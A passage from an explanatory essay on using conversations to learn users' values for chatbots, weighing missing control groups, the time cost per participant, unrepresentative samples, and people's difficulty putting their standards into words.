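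Two more groups would make the results easier to interpret. One would have the conversation without any suggestions. The other would only label the clips twice, which would show how much people's answers change without a conversation. The month's delay can't rule out that a lasting standard came from the guide, because an opinion that a chatbot has changed can stay changed for months, as the conspiracy experiment shows.

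### Fifteen minutes per person

These methods take much more of people's time than a click does. The conversation about respect took 16 minutes on average and covered one value. The interview and votes for the moral graph took a median of 15 minutes and used about 35,000 tokens (pieces of text) of computing per person. If a million users each spent 16 minutes discussing how warm a chatbot should be, that would total about 267,000 hours. A developer would do better to hold such conversations with a random sample, or only with users for whom the answer makes a difference.

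The people who take part may also be unusual. Those in the orchard study averaged 24 years old and came from one university. The sample for the moral graph matched the country on three traits, but everyone in it had signed up for paid online studies. On a real platform, the users who accept an invitation to discuss their values will probably be those who enjoy doing so, and most others will ignore it, just as few people use the feed controls.

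Conversation also favours people who can put their standards into words. One participant in the driverless car study said they had settled several hard cases by "vibes". Wilson's poster experiment suggested that people who have to give reasons may fall back on whatever is easiest to say. A nurse who knows how to break bad news well might give a chatbot an incomplete and misleading account of how she does it. The system could also ask her to choose between pairs of answers, and if her choices conflict with her stated reasons, it should ask her about the difference before deciding which to rely on.
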